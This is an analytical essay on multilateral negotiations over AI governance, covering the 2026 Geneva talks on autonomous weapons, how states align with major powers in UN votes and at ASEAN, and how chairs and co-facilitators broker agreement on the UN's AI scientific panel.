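
| Stage | What states would do | What they would produce | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority proposal, early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 | New binding rules |
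| Thursday evening, in brackets | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | "Protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | Mainly existing law, with new rules "where necessary" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" | Existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument" | "Prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Adopted on Saturday before 5:00 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" | Not specified |

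The talks were due to end at 6 p.m. on Friday. As the deadline approached, Russian and American delegates huddled around the talks' Swiss president, Julien Thöni, according to *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. One diplomat thought positions were converging, but another called them "very, very entrenched". The delegates later had to cram into a smaller room upstairs because technicians needed the main hall for the opening ceremony of the world chess championship. At one point, 15 of them broke away to confer on a staircase.

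During the night the majority gave up one phrase after another. The "framework protocol" first became a protocol. The next version was an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, which states would presume to be a protocol. The version after that had binding and non-binding "elements" and no presumption. These middle versions resemble the French hybrid. By 2:00 the draft contained no commitment on legal status. Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", Løvold writes, and by 3:30 both were gone.

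The order of the drafts shows how much of the weakening Russia caused alone. Russia was reportedly the only government to object to the 2:00 text, and the majority lost the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions because of its refusal. The binding protocol had disappeared earlier, in concessions meant to win over the United States as well. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans were looking for a way to agree while the Russians were filibustering. That may be true of how they behaved on the night, but both governments had opposed a binding text from the start. It is also uncertain whether everyone else would have accepted the 2:00 version, because governments that disliked it had no need to object while Russia was doing so.

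### Why the majority gave way

The experts' mandate ended in 2026. If the conference had agreed on nothing, the CCW would have had no group working on autonomous weapons. The majority considered that worse than a weak mandate, and their spokesmen said so in public. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," Meyer told reporters on Friday. Meyer was sincerely appealing for compromise, but the statement also showed Russia that the majority would accept very little.

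Russia had less to fear from failure, since a collapse would have left its weapons programmes free of new rules. But it had some reason to want a mandate, because talks it can veto suit it better than talks elsewhere that it can't. This may be why it accepted the final text.

The Russian head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations. A diplomat in that position is hard to bargain with because nobody in the room can change his orders or check whether he has described them correctly. The other delegations could only try another draft or let the conference fail.

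Thöni's options as president were limited too. He let the conference work from stronger drafts to weaker ones, which helps a reluctant member, as in the earlier example of two competing drafts. To reverse the order, he would have had to show Russia a weak text on Monday and trust 100 governments to reject it. They might have done so early in the week, but their threat to walk out would not have been credible after an all-night session. But he could keep the delegates talking, and he did so for nearly 11 hours after the deadline, with the two most important objectors close at hand, until he had a text that nobody blocked. A less persistent chair might well have closed the meeting on Friday evening without an agreed text.

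### What the mandate settles and what it postpones

The adopted mandate gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument. The group is also to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to A News.

The majority therefore got the 2028 date it wanted but lost nearly everything else. The main advance on the 2023 mandate, a small one for three years' work, is that the group must now produce an instrument rather than only elements of one.

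A mandate to "elaborate" an agreement can be as strong as one to "negotiate" it. In 2019 the General Assembly passed a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty. But that resolution specified a convention, while the Geneva mandate refers only to "an instrument", which could be a treaty, a code of conduct or a political declaration.

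This gap made agreement possible. A government that wants a treaty can tell its public that drafting has begun, and Thöni himself said that the CCW had "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument". A government that opposes a treaty can say, just as accurately, that it has not agreed to draft one. The ambiguity is greater than in a phrase such as "appropriate" testing, because it covers the legal force of the whole document.

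The postponed questions will return in a less favourable setting. The experts have to agree on the content of the instrument, including whether it prohibits anything, and on a recommendation about its legal form. The parties then have to adopt the result. Any party can object at each stage. A state that would not accept the word "negotiate" in 2026 has not promised to accept a protocol in 2028, and it can now say that the mandate did not require one.

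Postponing a decision is sometimes useful, because governments change and delegates who have agreed on the content of rules may find it easier to agree on their legal form. The expert group's record partly supports this, since it moved from general principles in 2019 to fairly specific limits on targets and operations in 2023. But the September session moved in the opposite direction, with the same delegations and consensus rule.

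Reports differ on whether the conference also adopted a full final declaration, in which the parties review how they have carried out the convention. The 2021 conference adopted one, and EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) says the 2026 conference did too. But that article appeared on Friday afternoon, more than 12 hours before the session ended, so it was probably describing a draft. After the session, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, regretted that procedural disagreements had prevented the conference from reviewing the convention's implementation. Løvold mentions only a "final report". The conference therefore probably adopted a report containing the mandate but no full declaration. If so, the procedural dispute prevented the parties from completing their five-yearly review of the existing rules on mines, incendiary weapons and other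 weapons, which was a loss even for governments with no interest in AI.

### Achievement or missed opportunity

Nakamitsu called the mandate a "significant achievement". She acknowledged that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted more, but said the way to a binding instrument was "still open". The Swiss foreign ministry also described the mandate as a significant step forward for humanitarian disarmament, in a press release reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

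The ICRC said it "regrets" the failure to agree on a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. It urged governments to act on the call for negotiations that 163 states had backed at the UN the month before. Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said the conference was "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to an Associated Press report in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

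They were all describing the same mandate, and disagreed mainly about what would have happened without it. Nakamitsu compared it with a collapse that ended the talks, which made two more years and a duty to produce something a gain. Several campaigners thought a collapse would have pushed willing governments to negotiate elsewhere, without a Russian veto. They saw the mandate as a loss because it gave hesitant governments a reason to stay. Each judgement also suited the person making it, since UN officials and the host country wanted their conference to succeed, and Løvold and others had been arguing for a different process before it ended.

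Calling the mandate "significant" seems generous. It allows the talks to continue, but it contains no rule, and it returns the dispute to a group in which the United States and Russia had removed a human check on targets two months earlier. The campaigners are right about that, though Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute went a little too far in calling the agreement "empty". Russia accepted a deadline for producing an instrument and failed to rule out a binding one. Nakamitsu urged governments to start work as early as the following Monday.

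## How members aligned with a major power affect the outcome

When the Brazilian ambassador said in Geneva that "nobody's innocent", he suspected that other governments also opposed the text but were letting Russia object for them. Delegations also sometimes suspect that a small state is objecting on behalf of a large one. In both cases, the list of objectors does not reliably show who wanted the text stopped.

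### Alignment, pressure, payment and shared interest

An aligned member is a state whose position in a forum tends to follow that of a major power, whatever the reason. The state may be under pressure because it expects to lose something, such as market access or military protection, if it opposes the major power. It may expect something in return, such as aid or investment. Or it may share the major power's interest, in which case it would take the same position even if the major power had no view.

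A state may side with a major power because of payment, pressure or a shared interest, and the cause affects how others can change its position. Other governments can outbid a payment, and they can offset pressure by supporting the state so that it does not face the pressure alone. Neither helps much against a shared interest, which can only be addressed by changing the text. Governments seldom admit to pressure or payment, so outsiders usually have to infer the cause from timing, leaks and behaviour on other questions. The causes also overlap, because a government that depends on another country's investment may come to regard that country's interests as its own.

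### What voting records can measure

Researchers usually measure alignment using votes in the UN General Assembly. The simplest method counts how often two states vote the same way, but the result depends on what the Assembly votes on. Suppose a state agrees with the United States on eight resolutions out of ten. If the Assembly adds ten resolutions the next year on a conflict where the two disagree, their agreement falls from 80% to 40%, although neither state has changed its position.

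Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, estimated an "ideal point" for each state from 1946 to 2012. The model places states along a line that reflects their attitude to the American-led liberal order. Each resolution has two cut-off points on the line. States on one side of both tend to vote yes, those on the other side tend to vote no, and those in between tend to abstain. The model finds the positions that best fit the recorded votes. When the General Assembly votes on the same resolution in different years, the cut-offs stay fixed, so the model treats a state that changes its vote as having moved.

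The results depend little on which votes are included. According to notes on the dataset copied by Researchclopedia, versions built from different sets of votes have correlations of over 0.98, but the remaining differences could matter.

An ideal point, a score based on hundreds of a state's votes, shows the state's position but not how it came to hold it. Relying on so many votes keeps a few matches from being mistaken for alignment. In late 2025, for example, the United States and North Korea, which are not allies, voted the same way on two resolutions about military AI. But two governments could still have similar scores because their interests are similar, even if neither follows the other.

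Measuring alignment on a single dimension also leaves out a good deal. A state could agree with the United States on trade and human rights but disagree with it on AI. In *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, Bailey and Voeten (2018) reanalyzed the data to look for a second dimension.

The most serious limitation of these scores is that they can only be calculated from votes. The Assembly created its AI panel in 2025 without a vote, and the G20 and the CCW almost never vote. *Estimating ideal points from UN General Assembly sponsorship data* (2022) instead uses the lists of states that sponsor each resolution, which capture support that a state volunteers. Neither method records a delegate's private request that the chair remove a sentence.

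### Steinberg on power behind the consensus rule

Steinberg (2002), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, argues that members' equal right to object has been largely for show in trade negotiations at the WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). He distinguishes law-based bargaining, in which members rely on the rules, from power-based bargaining, in which strong states use means from outside the rules, such as access to their markets. Law-based bargaining leaves nobody worse off, since anyone can refuse, and the gains are roughly balanced. Power-based bargaining gives strong states more influence than the formal procedure shows, so the results are lopsided and may leave some members worse off.

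Steinberg finds that GATT members launched rounds of trade talks through law-based bargaining but concluded them, and made their binding commitments, through power-based bargaining. For example, at the end of the Uruguay Round in the 1990s, the United States and the European Community left the old GATT and joined the new WTO, which ended their old obligations to any country that rejected the new package. A reluctant country could still refuse, but it would then lose the terms it already had with them. In terms of the five-state model, the strong states had made the reversion outcome worse for everyone else.

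He also explains that strong states keep a rule that lets weak ones object because they learn from the objections which proposals will cause trouble, and they use that information when they set the agenda. He calls the arrangement "organized hypocrisy" because members claim to be equal while the strong ones determine the outcome.

Steinberg's argument applies only partly to AI. The United States and the European Community usually wanted a trade deal and could act together to get one. On AI, the two leading powers are rivals, so they use their informal influence toward different ends. The United States has also mostly wanted AI forums to do less, which is easier to get under consensus than a text that others dislike. It does have leverage outside the rules, above all advanced chips and models. The Carolina Principles fit Steinberg's account most closely, because a powerful host set the agenda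 and nobody blocked the outcome.

### A patron in the five-state model

In the five-state model, State B's ideal text on testing is at 4 and the reversion outcome is 0, so B accepts any text up to 8. If B depends on a patron that opposes any text, and defying the patron lowers B's payoff by 2 units, B will sign only texts between 2 and 6, because the text itself must be at least 2 units better for B than no text to make up for that loss.

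A host that could previously collect four signatures for an opt-in declaration at 7 now has to weaken the text to 6 or lose B's signature. The weaker text suits C, whose ideal is 6, but D and E each lose a unit, so they have to decide whether B's signature is worth the loss.

The patron gains more if the forum works by consensus and the patron punishes B for failing to object. Suppose A, the most reluctant state, is not a member. Without pressure, B's ceiling of 8 would then apply to everyone, but the patron's threat lowers it to 6. If the patron can raise the penalty above 4 units, B has to object to every text, which gives the patron a veto in a forum it does not belong to.

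The other members can push back. If B loses a unit of their goodwill by objecting alone, it will again tolerate a text at 7. A major power therefore has a reason to want two aligned members in the forum instead of one.

The cause of alignment is hard to establish because different causes can lead to the same decision. In the model, B would reject the text at 7 if its patron threatened it with a loss of 2 units for accepting or promised it 2 units for refusing. B would also reject the text if it had no patron and its own ideal were 3.

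An aligned state can help a major power in several ways. It can object on the major power's behalf, or join its objection so that it is less isolated, as Belarus did for Russia in Geneva in 2024. It can ask for weaker wording while the text is still a draft. After the experts' session on autonomous weapons in September 2026, Nicole van Rooijen, the head of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia "and their allies" of trying to do this, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). She may well be right about the allies, but the public reports name only the United States and Russia. An aligned state can also stay off a list of signatories, which attracts little attention. If it holds the chair, it can decide whether there is a text.

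### ASEAN in Phnom Penh, July 2012

The best-documented case of the last kind comes from outside AI, in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which works by consensus. In July 2012, when Cambodia chaired the ten-member group, its foreign ministers failed to issue a joint communiqué. They had issued one after each of their 44 previous annual meetings, going back to 1967.

They disagreed about the South China Sea, where China's claims overlap with those of several members. Chinese and Philippine vessels had confronted each other at Scarborough Shoal that spring. A Chinese state oil company had also invited bids to drill in Vietnam's exclusive economic zone, the waters where a coastal state controls the resources. The Philippines and Vietnam wanted the communiqué to mention both.

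Thayer (2012), in *ASEAN's Code of Conduct in the South China Sea*, uses a leaked record of the ASEAN foreign ministers' private session on 9 July 2012 to reconstruct their argument over the joint communiqué. The Cambodian foreign minister, Hor Namhong, had given the drafting to his colleagues from Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam. Four of the draft's 132 paragraphs dealt with the South China Sea, and the ministers disagreed over paragraph 16, which referred to Scarborough Shoal and exclusive economic zones.

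The ministers of the Philippines, Vietnam, Malaysia and Singapore wanted the communiqué to address the incidents, and Indonesia's minister later offered wording. Thailand, Laos and Myanmar talked about calm and good relations with China. Brunei said it could support the statement but would be guided by the chair. Thayer sees a "majority consensus" for mentioning the incidents, which is fair if Brunei counts as a supporter.

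Hor Namhong spoke last and announced that there was no consensus. He argued that ASEAN had never named particular islands in its talks with China and that the Law of the Sea Convention already defined the zones. When the Philippine minister, Albert del Rosario, complained of violations at the shoal, Hor Namhong replied, "We are not a tribunal", and proposed leaving the paragraph out.

The ministers then tried other wording. Indonesia suggested "affected shoal", and Malaysia suggested "disputed area". Cambodia's Hor Namhong said he could support "disputed areas", but Vietnam's minister objected that its EEZ was not in dispute and that some countries were trying to make it so. The record ends soon afterwards. At this point Vietnam could not accept the compromise, although accounts of the meeting tend to describe Cambodia as refusing everything.

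According to Thayer, over the next four days the Indonesian and Singaporean ministers persuaded the Philippines and Vietnam to accept a compromise, but Cambodia rejected it. By one account the communiqué went through 18 drafts. At the last meeting Hor Namhong picked up his papers and stormed out. TODAY's *ASEAN fails to reach consensus* (2012) reported that Sihasak Phuangketkeow, a senior Thai official, said Cambodia had rejected wording the other nine members had agreed on.

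Cambodia's ambassador in Manila, Hos (2012), gave a different count in *Communiqué only through full consensus*. He wrote that eight of the ten members had accepted everything except paragraph 16, and that the Philippines and Vietnam had tried to "sabotage and hijack" the meeting. He said del Rosario had called the reference to the Philippines' dispute non-negotiable and had insisted that any communiqué include it. Hos added that a chair who issued a text without full consensus would have violated ASEAN's charter.

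Hos was right about the rule, and probably right that the Philippines and Vietnam were stubborn at first. But his claim that they held out until the last day conflicts with both Thayer's account and the Thai official's. The most useful witness is K. Shanmugam of Singapore, which had no claim in the sea, although he had helped look for the compromise. On the day of the failure, he said that a majority had agreed and that the chair's role was "to forge a complete consensus amongst all" (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs and Minister for Law K Shanmugam*, 2012). He also said that "silence is not neutral either", rejecting the idea that leaving the subject out would avoid taking sides.

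Many observers concluded that Cambodia had acted for China. Ernest Bower wrote in CSIS's *China Reveals Its Hand on ASEAN in Phnom Penh* that people who were present substantiated reports that Cambodian officials had shown the drafts to Chinese contacts. He thought China had used its growing economic power to press Cambodia. Thayer quotes an unnamed diplomat who said that "China bought the chair", and a Chinese scholar close to the Ministry of State Security who said, "We co-ordinated very well with Cambodia in that case". The Phnom Penh Post reported that Cambodia's ambassador to Thailand called the allegation that China had seen and vetoed the draft "extremely disparaging and slanderous", but Thayer points out that she did not directly deny it.

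*Conflict among ASEAN members over the South China Sea issue*, published by the Japanese research institute IDE-JETRO, attributes the failure to the members' conflicting interests and Cambodia's inexperience as chair, as well as to its closeness to China. Inexperience could explain Hor Namhong's brusqueness, but not why he kept rejecting compromises for four days, when accepting one was the obvious way out for a nervous host.

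Cambodia's alignment with China best explains the outcome. Cambodia had no dispute of its own at stake, had already pushed in April for ASEAN to bring China into its internal discussions, and accepted considerable damage to its standing among its neighbours. Whether it acted under pressure, for payment or out of conviction is much less certain. The evidence that China paid for Cambodia's position is an anonymous remark and the scale of Chinese investment, and Cambodia might have needed no instructions because it had good relations with China to protect.

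Holding the chair made it easier for Hor Namhong to refuse. The chair in Cancún had declared a consensus over another member's objection. In Phnom Penh, Hor Namhong declared that there was no consensus, although by the end the objection was mainly his own. An ordinary member would have had to object from the floor, but he could present his refusal as a judgment that the members had not agreed, and no minister directly challenged him. The ministers therefore issued no communiqué at all, losing its passages on a regional human rights declaration and on ASEAN's next secretary-general too.

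Indonesia's foreign minister, Marty Natalegawa, visited Manila, Hanoi, Bangkok, Phnom Penh and Singapore on 18 and 19 July to repair the damage. He settled six points with del Rosario, got the other ministers to agree to them, and left Hor Namhong, as chair, to publish them on 20 July. In the six points, the ministers reaffirmed existing agreements with China, called for an early code of conduct at sea, and endorsed international law, self-restraint and the peaceful settlement of disputes.

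The six points mention neither Scarborough Shoal nor the EEZs. Hos said, with some justification, that they resembled what Cambodia had been proposing all along. Natalegawa restored the appearance of unity within a week, but largely on the terms of Cambodia, which had broken it. China, whose interests Cambodia had protected, then said that all parties must strictly observe the existing declaration on conduct before talks on a code could go ahead.

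### Who signed the military AI declarations

REAIM is a different kind of test, because a state that wants to please a major power can simply decline to sign. The lists of signatories have varied considerably.

| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 on the day, 45 later | No | No |

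The Reuters report on the 2026 summit, as carried by ThePrint, leaves China out of the first two texts, which seems right only for the second. China did join the first, the call to action in The Hague.

China's refusal to endorse the 2024 statement made little difference to the number of governments that did. That number should have fallen if many governments at these summits followed Beijing's lead, but few such governments may have attended. China itself appears to have refused because of the nuclear language, so its own interests explain the refusal better than alignment does.

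The American refusal in 2026 coincided with a much larger fall. Several delegates and attendees told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about how the relationship would develop, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. None of them reported a threat. A government that does not know what the United States will want next year has a reason to avoid signing anything.

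Most of the governments closest to the United States signed the text. Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine all endorsed it on the day, and several of them depend heavily on American arms. If fear of crossing Washington had decided who signed, they should have been the least likely to sign. That fear may have mattered more to countries with less interest in the subject.

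Two other explanations fit at least as well. The UN researcher Yasmin Afina pointed out that the 2026 text was more concrete than its predecessors. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", since each wanted responsible limits but did not want to limit itself while its adversaries went ahead. This gives governments their own reason not to sign, which becomes stronger when the largest military powers decline. A government can decide that a pledge is pointless without the United States and China even if it has no interest in pleasing either.

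Ten more states had joined by the time Spain published its longer list, which suggests that some governments missing in February had not yet finished their internal approvals. Alignment with a major power therefore probably reduced the number of signatures, but interest and timing could account for most of the fall.

### The vote on the scientific panel

On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

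The United States had asked for the vote, and its representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution that created both pass without a vote. In between, it was the only country to push back at a Security Council debate on AI and then skipped the launch of the dialogue, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. CSIS also quotes the administration's AI plan, which describes international AI bodies as open to Chinese influence. Two of the panel's members are from the United States, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), so the objection was evidently to the institution and not to a lack of Americans on it.

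The result is strong evidence that American allies do not automatically follow the United States on AI. No European ally voted with it. Cyprus spoke in favour of the panel on behalf of the EU and many partners, including Australia, Canada, South Korea and Israel. Israel votes with the United States at the UN more reliably than almost any other country, yet it joined this statement welcoming a panel that the United States had just tried to stop.

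Paraguay is the most likely case of alignment with the United States, since it broke with the developing countries' bloc, the Group of 77 and China, which regretted that anyone had called a vote. The UN's account gives no reason for Paraguay's vote, so doubts it shared with the United States about the UN's role would explain it equally well. Ukraine said it supported the panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia, who it said had close links to Russian institutions. That objection was unrelated to the United States.

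Many governments recorded no position, however. Only 121 of the Assembly's 193 members voted, compared with 177 on one of the military AI resolutions about two months earlier. Some may have stayed away to avoid choosing between the United States and the developing countries' bloc, but absence is weak evidence of this because attendance varies a lot. In August 2025, for example, 134 states voted on the text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, which had little to do with their disputes over AI.

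China and most developing countries supported the panel. Shared interests explain this more simply than alignment with China does. The Group of 77 wants computing power, skills and a say in decisions for its members, and China has adopted those demands. At the Security Council debate, China warned against letting AI governance become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". China is at least as likely to have followed the bloc's position as to have set it.

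### The votes on military AI and autonomous weapons

The Assembly's votes on weapons are a better test, because the United States and Russia were on the same side in 2025. The table compares two of them with the panel vote. The figures for the weapons votes come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
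|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command systems, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | The same five, plus Argentina, Britain, the Central African Republic and France |
| Members of the scientific panel, 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | Paraguay, United States |

No country voted with the United States all three times, so any government that was following American instructions did not do so on every vote. Israel joined the United States on the two military texts and Paraguay only on the panel. Argentina joined it only on nuclear command and abstained on military AI.

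Britain and France opposed the nuclear text but not the other military one. The nuclear text demanded human control of the systems that command nuclear weapons. Both countries have nuclear weapons, as do the United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea. All six have an interest in keeping the Assembly out of nuclear command, which explains their votes better than alliances do, particularly since some of them are bitter enemies. Alignment is a better guess for Argentina, which has no nuclear weapons and a president close to Donald Trump. It may also explain why Belarus, a close Russian ally, abstained on military AI, though abstaining is a cautious way to show support.

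The resolutions on autonomous weapons have passed every year since 2023. In the First Committee, the disarmament committee of all UN members, 164 states supported the first one, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots. The campaign reported votes of 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions in 2024 (*161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024) and 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions in 2025 (*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). Support then rose to 163 (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

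The fall from 164 to 156 is probably mostly chance rather than a slow loss of support. The full Assembly votes again a few weeks after the committee, usually on the same text, and the two totals can differ by more than eight votes, partly because small delegations cannot attend every meeting. The forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* gives 152 votes in favour in the full Assembly in 2023, 12 fewer than in the committee. In 2024 the total rose by five between the two votes because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada voted yes the second time.

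The United States did not oppose the resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024, but it voted against it in 2025. If many governments took their position from the United States, the number of votes against should have risen sharply. It rose only from three to five, and one of the two additional votes was the American one.

So neither the United States nor Russia brings many followers into open opposition. That matters little in Geneva, where their own objections were enough to water down the outcome, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A major power with a seat in a consensus forum can manage without followers. It needs them where it has no seat, as with China at ASEAN, or where it doesn't want to be seen objecting. The votes can't rule out that followers help to hide a power's objections, because a state can vote for a resolution in New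 York and still work quietly to weaken a draft in Geneva.

### Statements from a single camp

A major power can avoid all these difficulties by inviting only governments likely to agree with it. The resulting statement shows what one camp will say when it doesn't have to accommodate the other.

In the one-page *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories to the American-led partnership support "pro-innovation regulation" and plan to cooperate on energy, critical minerals and semiconductors. They also intend to explore ways to "jointly export our AI stack", meaning the chips, models and software that an AI system needs. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear. The signatories' position on regulation is more definite than the one in the New Delhi declaration. Even these aligned governments commit themselves to very little,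 though, saying only that they "aim to", "endeavor to" and "intend to" act.

China and the countries aligned with it have taken up different subjects. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Yao (2026) writes that the World AI Cooperation Organization is meant to serve as a cooperation platform for developing countries and promote a "more equitable and open" system of governance. Yao calls security risks a "bottom-line issue" and complains that Western countries have played down safety, but most of the report's proposals concern computing power, training and open-source models.

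The partnership statement is firmer only about growth, which its sponsor wanted, and is no stronger on safety even though China had no veto over it. This suggests that disagreement between the camps is not the main obstacle to strong safety texts, since each camp should otherwise produce a stronger text on its own. The organisation is too new to judge, and its members joined for access to technology at least as much as for rules.

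Alignment explains almost nothing about these memberships, because the sponsors chose whom to invite and the states that would have objected never had to say so. Joining one camp also doesn't commit a government to it on every issue. Yao reports that the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China, Russia and India, adopted a declaration placing the UN at the centre of AI governance. But India also signed the pro-innovation declaration with the United States in February 2026.

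## How third parties broker agreement

A broker helps opposed parties find a text they can all accept. Indonesia's foreign minister acted as a broker when he toured his neighbours' capitals to repair the ASEAN split of July 2012. Because the parties can still refuse, a broker can help only if there is a text they would all prefer to having no agreement. Parties often miss such a text because each government has a reason to hide how much it would concede.

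### What a broker can add

In the five-state example, State A would accept a text as strict as 2 but tells the others it can't go above 1. State D would accept anything better than nothing but says it will walk out if the text is below 3. If both stick to what they have said, the talks collapse, although both would have accepted a text at 2. A broker who has heard their true limits in private can propose 2 as its own idea, so neither state has to admit it was bluffing.

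The broker has rescued a deal, but A's real ceiling is still 2, and few brokers have the means to raise it alone.

The Swedish political scientist Jonas Tallberg has done the most to explain why states give this job to the chair. *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining* (Tallberg, 2002) points out that every multilateral conference has a chair with a mandate to manage the agenda and broker agreements. His later article, *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, lists representing the group to outsiders as a third function alongside these two. The chair carries out these functions using control over procedure and information that the other delegations lack.

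A chair can also use the same resources to serve its own interests. In Tallberg's account, chairs both make agreement more likely and tilt the result toward what they want. Tallberg examined, among other cases, the European Union's treaty talks in 2000, which France chaired. France and Germany ended up with equal votes in the EU's Council, as France had wanted, although Germany had over 20 million more people.

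Blavoukos and Bourantonis find that a chair's influence also depends on whether powerful members support the chair's initiatives, and on the mandate and decision rules the chair works under.

William Zartman and Saadia Touval studied mediation in wars and hostage crises, where the broker usually lacks a chair's formal powers. In a 1985 article, they distinguished three roles. A communicator carries messages between parties that will not talk directly. A formulator also suggests wording or a package. A manipulator uses its own power to change what the parties gain from agreeing, for example with aid, guarantees or threats. They argued that a mediator does not have to be impartial. A mediator close to one side can be useful to the other because it may be able to persuade the first to make a concession. Mediators also usually take on the job because they want something from the outcome.

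Almost every broker in the AI talks has been a communicator or a formulator. The United States and, to a lesser degree, China are best placed to manipulate the incentives, by offering or withholding chips and models, but both are parties to the dispute.

### Who does the brokering

| Broker | What it can offer | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal chair | Control of the agenda, the drafts and the gavel | May have a stake in the dispute | Cambodia in ASEAN, 2012 |
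| Appointed co-facilitators | Control of the draft and regular access to every delegation | No power to reward or punish anyone | Spain and Costa Rica at the UN, 2025 |
| Host government | Invitations, staff, money and a date | Needs a success to announce | India, 2026 |
| Uninvolved state | Credibility with both sides | No control over the official text | Singapore, hosting scientists in 2025 |
| UN officials | Legal advice, continuity and lists of candidates | Cannot press the members they serve | The Secretary-General, proposing the AI panel's members |
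| Private or scientific bodies | Talks that commit no government | No government has to adopt the result | International Dialogues on AI Safety |

These roles overlap. Blavoukos and Bourantonis note that a chair may be a third party with no direct stake or one of the negotiating parties, and Switzerland was both host and chair in November 2026. None of these roles automatically gives a broker private knowledge of what the parties would accept. Governments confide in a broker they trust, so a chair they distrust may learn less than a junior official in the secretariat.

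### The usual order of work

A broker normally starts with separate confidential meetings, which EU diplomats call confessionals. The chair asks each delegation privately what it could accept, rather than what it prefers. A government can still bluff, but it has less reason to if it expects the broker to use its answer to find a deal and keep the source secret.

The broker then writes a single negotiating text and revises it after each round of talks. Because the draft belongs to none of the delegations, they can all criticise it without losing face. When each delegation brings its own draft, the talks become a contest over which one to use. The Law of the Sea conference adopted the single-text method in 1975, when its committee chairs prepared a non-binding text as a basis for talks. Whoever writes the text also chooses what to leave out, and a delegation has to work and use up goodwill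 to get an omitted idea back in.

Difficult passages go to small drafting groups. A dozen people can try out wording much faster than 190 can, and they are more likely to admit what they could accept. But the governments outside the room may reject the result, as some did at the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit.

Once only a few disputes remain, the broker can link them, so that a government gives way on one paragraph in return for its preferred wording in another. Underdal's law does not cover such package deals. A broker is well placed to suggest one, because a government that suggested it first would reveal its limits.

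Brokers present the compromise text late because delegations tend to reopen anything they see early. The broker removes the remaining brackets, guesses which package might pass, and asks the parties to accept it whole. The broker's own preferences matter most at this stage. In the five-state example, every state would accept any text above 0 and up to 2, so a broker that dislikes rules could offer 0.5 at the last minute and still get agreement.

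A broker can make the parties answer by setting a deadline. Deadlines work best on the parties most afraid that the talks will fail, so setting one often determines, perhaps unintentionally, who will make the last concession.

### Drafting the UN's scientific panel

The General Assembly's resolution of August 2025 illustrates these steps well because the UN published successive drafts. In September 2024, leaders had decided in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy, to create a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue on AI governance. They had not settled who would choose the scientists or what the dialogue would produce.

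In November 2024 the President of the General Assembly, Philémon Yang, appointed the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica as co-facilitators (Spain's foreign ministry, *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations*, 2025). This paired a developing country with a European one that would be expected to side with other rich countries. The two ambassadors, Héctor Gómez Hernández and Maritza Chan Valverde, held their first meeting with governments on 17 January 2025.

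The co-facilitators began with common ground. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) gathered points from the first consultations and was not presented as proposed wording. In a covering letter, the United Nations (2025) explained that the paper included only elements "where broad convergence has been observed". The co-facilitators left the hard questions for the zero draft, their first full text, of 19 March. The calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists five readings of that draft by 12 May and three of the next one by the end of the month.

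The main dispute was over who would control the experts. CSIS reports that Western states mostly wanted an independent panel that chose people on merit, while many developing countries put sovereignty first. Rahimi-Midani (2025) reports in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* that Iran openly said the selection "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States" and that others quietly agreed.

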